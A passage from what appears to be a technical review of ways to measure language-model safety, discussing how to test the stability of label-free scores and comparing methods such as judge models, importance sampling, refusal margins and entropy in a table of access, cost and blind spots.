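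To test what the score depends on, the evaluator could replace the auditor and judge with prompt sets and word lists, and compute partial η² for each. A large value for the tested model could partly reflect its tokenizer, which also affects raw margins. Comparing versions of the model that use the same tokenizer would avoid this.

Rewording the prompts, or drawing new ones on the same subjects, would test whether a label-free score is stable. Recomputing the margin from the same prompt and model would not, because the result doesn't change. If rewording changed which of two models ranked higher, the score would be too unstable to choose between them.

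### The methods side by side

The table assumes that the evaluator already has suitable prompts. It includes importance sampling, which combines likelihoods with a judge.

| Method | Access needed | Where labels enter | Cost | Main blind spots | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Written answers | Every answer | Highest; over an hour per answer in some sciences | Differences in background and in how people weigh dangers | Other raters |
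| Judge model | Written answers | The judge's training or instructions | Generating and judging every answer | Empty agreement, added warnings, new attacks and models | Human labels and other judges |
| Judge plus some human labels | Written answers | Human labels on a sample | Same as a judge, plus the sample | Rare harms, and error rates that change | Human labels on toxic comments and unsafe answers |
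| Importance sampling | Model weights | A judge marks the sampled answers | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling | Harms that the altered copy doesn't produce | Ordinary sampling on five models |
| N-GLARE | Hidden states | Choice of jailbreaks and refusal text | Under 1% of red-teaming runtime | Comparisons between unrelated models | Red-teaming results for 36 models |
| SafeVec (RAS) | Hidden states of related models | Judged attack success for 20 models | 22 prompts per model after setup | Harms other than lost refusal | Judged answers from 18 model versions |
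| Refusal margin | First-token scores | Prompts and word lists | One pass per prompt | Unlisted wording, reasoning models, harms without a stock refusal | Judged jailbreaks on four models |
| Response entropy | All next-token probabilities | Cutoff | One generated answer per prompt | Confident harmful answers and unusual refusals | Judged jailbreaks on four models |
| Log-probability margin | Likelihood of supplied text | Good and bad reference answers | One pass per reference answer | Shifts caused by harmless fine-tuning | Judged answers from fine-tuned copies of one model |
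| Perplexity of harmful text | Likelihood of supplied text | The texts and their ratings | One pass per text | Familiar or unfamiliar wording | Bias tests and generated text, mostly from older models |
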